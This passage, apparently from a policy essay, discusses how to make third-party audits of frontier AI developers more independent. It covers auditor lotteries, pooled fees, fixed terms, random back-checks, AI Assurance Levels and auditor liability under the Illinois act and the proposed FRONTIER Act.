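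The same insurer could be a good monitor of smaller accidents. If a data breach would cost $500 million and had a 6% chance of happening each year, halving that risk would save the insurer $15 million a year on average. The insurer could offer a $12 million discount to a developer that adopts a $10 million safeguard, and both would be better off.

The government could require more coverage, but insurers have limited capital and may refuse to sell it. Mandatory insurance could support audits by giving insurers a reason to care about common accidents. It is a weak replacement for audits when the risks are catastrophic, which are the risks these laws mainly address, because the public would bear nearly all of the loss.

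### How much an audit can prove

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to keep auditors but make them more independent. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The proposal for standard contract terms is aimed at companies that shop around for auditors. If one auditor insists on publishing its findings and another lets the developer veto them, the developer can pick the second. If every contract guaranteed the same access and right to publish, the developer would gain less by shopping around. It could still pick an auditor with a reputation for being agreeable, because a contract can't standardise how an auditor uses its judgement.

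Brundage and colleagues also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. They considered this the best current practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. They recommend this soon for the leading developers.
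- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but isn't feasible yet.
- At AAL-4, the auditor monitors the company continuously and can rule out any significant deception by it. This isn't feasible yet either.

The levels would help outsiders distinguish a quick test from a deep investigation, which they can't do if both are called audits. In the signalling example, careful agents chose a strict monitor only when enough outsiders could recognise one. If customers or insurers asked for AAL-2, a careful developer would have a reason to pay for it. The Illinois act doesn't specify a level, so a developer could try to meet its audit requirement with a fairly shallow audit.

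But a high level mainly shows that an auditor was in a good position to find problems. An auditor with access to every file could still leave something out to keep its client. The level also needs a date, because developers constantly change their models. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions stop being true.

Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which already evaluate developers, helped write the paper, as did staff from Fathom and an AI insurance company. Their work gives them useful experience, but also an interest in persuading developers and governments to pay for more audits.

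### Removing the developer's influence

A lottery removes the developer's power to pick a friendly auditor. It can also give the auditor less reason to please the developer, because doing so doesn't improve its chances in the next draw. Drawing auditors by lot seems to have improved Italian towns' budgets, even though the towns still paid the auditors. A regulator could instead assign auditors according to the skills each developer's audit requires, but developers could then lobby the regulator for a friendly one. A lottery among auditors with the right skills would avoid much of this lobbying.

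Developers may have a legitimate objection to a particular auditor, for example because it also works for a rival and could leak secrets. The regulator could let each developer reject one auditor and then pick at random from the rest. If the four auditors find and report 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of problems, a developer would probably reject the strictest. The average share of problems reported would then fall from 75% to 70%, which is still better than the 60% that could result if the developer chose freely.

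With *pooled fees*, developers would pay into a central fund, which would pay auditors regardless of what they reported, as in Gujarat. The Illinois agency can already charge developers for the cost of administering the act, as Levi and colleagues note, so legislators could collect audit fees in a similar way. However, pooling fees does little good if the developer still picks the auditor, because the auditor then needs the developer's approval to get any money from the pool. It also does little good if the auditor sells the developer other services, so the auditor would need to stop selling them.

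Fixed terms protect an auditor from dismissal. If a developer had to keep its auditor for three years and then replace it, the auditor couldn't lose the contract by writing a harsh report or win a renewal by writing a favorable one. It would also have time to learn how the company works. But the developer would still choose the auditor and might offer its staff jobs when the term ended, so fixed terms work best alongside a lottery that assigns auditors and a ban on developers hiring their auditors' staff.

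A weaker alternative would let developers dismiss an auditor but require both sides to explain the reason to the regulator, much like the disclosure rule for listed American companies. An AI developer that dismissed an auditor after a disagreement would then at least attract attention.

### Catching lenient auditors

Unlike any of these changes, back-checks force an assigned auditor to do a thorough job, because a second team might find what the auditor missed or left out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require back-checks, and any that happen needn't be random or done by a different IVO. Gujarat's regulator left out back-checks when it adopted the rest of the reform, so officials could easily leave this power unused.

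AI audits may also need more frequent back-checks than factory audits. Auditors in Gujarat took many readings, so checking a fifth of them could reveal a pattern, but an IVO with three clients might write only six reports a year. In the earlier example, an IVO no longer gained by staying quiet once the chance of exposure reached a third. If a back-check had an 80% chance of catching an IVO that stayed quiet, the government would have to check about 42% of reports to make the chance of exposure that high.

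Back-checkers should test the same version of the model that the auditor tested, under the same conditions. If they tested a later version, they might miss a problem that the developer had since fixed, or blame the auditor for one that appeared after the audit.

An auditor has more to lose from having its failures exposed if it can be sued for them. The FRONTIER Act would mostly protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct to a high standard. An IVO that followed the rules would automatically be protected. The bill's fines for breaking its IVO rules apply to developers, so an IVO that hid a problem would mainly risk losing its licence.

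There is a reasonable argument for protecting IVOs from almost all liability. An IVO with $20 million in assets couldn't pay for a $100 billion disaster, and few organisations would volunteer for a job in which one honest mistake could ruin them. But the government could still make an IVO repay several years of fees if it knowingly left out a serious problem. A small organisation could afford that penalty, and it wouldn't deter honest ones from applying.

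### When few auditors are competent

Choosing auditors by lottery is pointless if only one organisation can do the job. Few outsiders have examined a leading AI developer's private records, and several of those few want to keep working with developers. The California State Assembly's *AB 1405* reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, warned legislators that AI auditing was still developing and expensive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry has also objected to federal plans for IVO audits, and quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime".

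Auditors' ties to developers make the shortage worse. Suppose each auditor has a 40% chance of being too close to a particular developer to audit it, and these ties are independent. With three auditors, there is a 35% chance that the developer has at most one eligible auditor, in which case a lottery would make no difference. With six auditors, the chance falls to about 4%. Real ties probably cluster around the biggest developers, so both chances would be higher for them.

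The shortage of experts is a good reason to start carefully, but letting developers choose their auditors doesn't create more experts. It may even slow the growth of the market if developers keep hiring the few auditors they know. A lottery with guaranteed fees could persuade new organisations to enter, as it did in Italy, where most of the accountants who joined the list had never audited a town. AI auditors have more to learn than accountants do, so newcomers might begin by working for an experienced auditor. The FRONTIER Act lets IVOs hire specialists for part of an assessment, under the same conflict-of-interest rules, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills could work together.

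Governments could begin with random back-checks while developers still pick their main auditors. This would need fewer people than replacing every chosen auditor, and public bodies such as CAISI could do some of the work because they don't depend on developers for money. The back-checks would also show how lenient the chosen auditors were, which nobody has measured. If the back-checks matched the auditors' reports, a lottery might not be worth introducing. If they didn't, governments would have evidence for a lottery, and by then more people would know how to do the audits.

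MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois's 2028 start date gave the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. The federal bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry.
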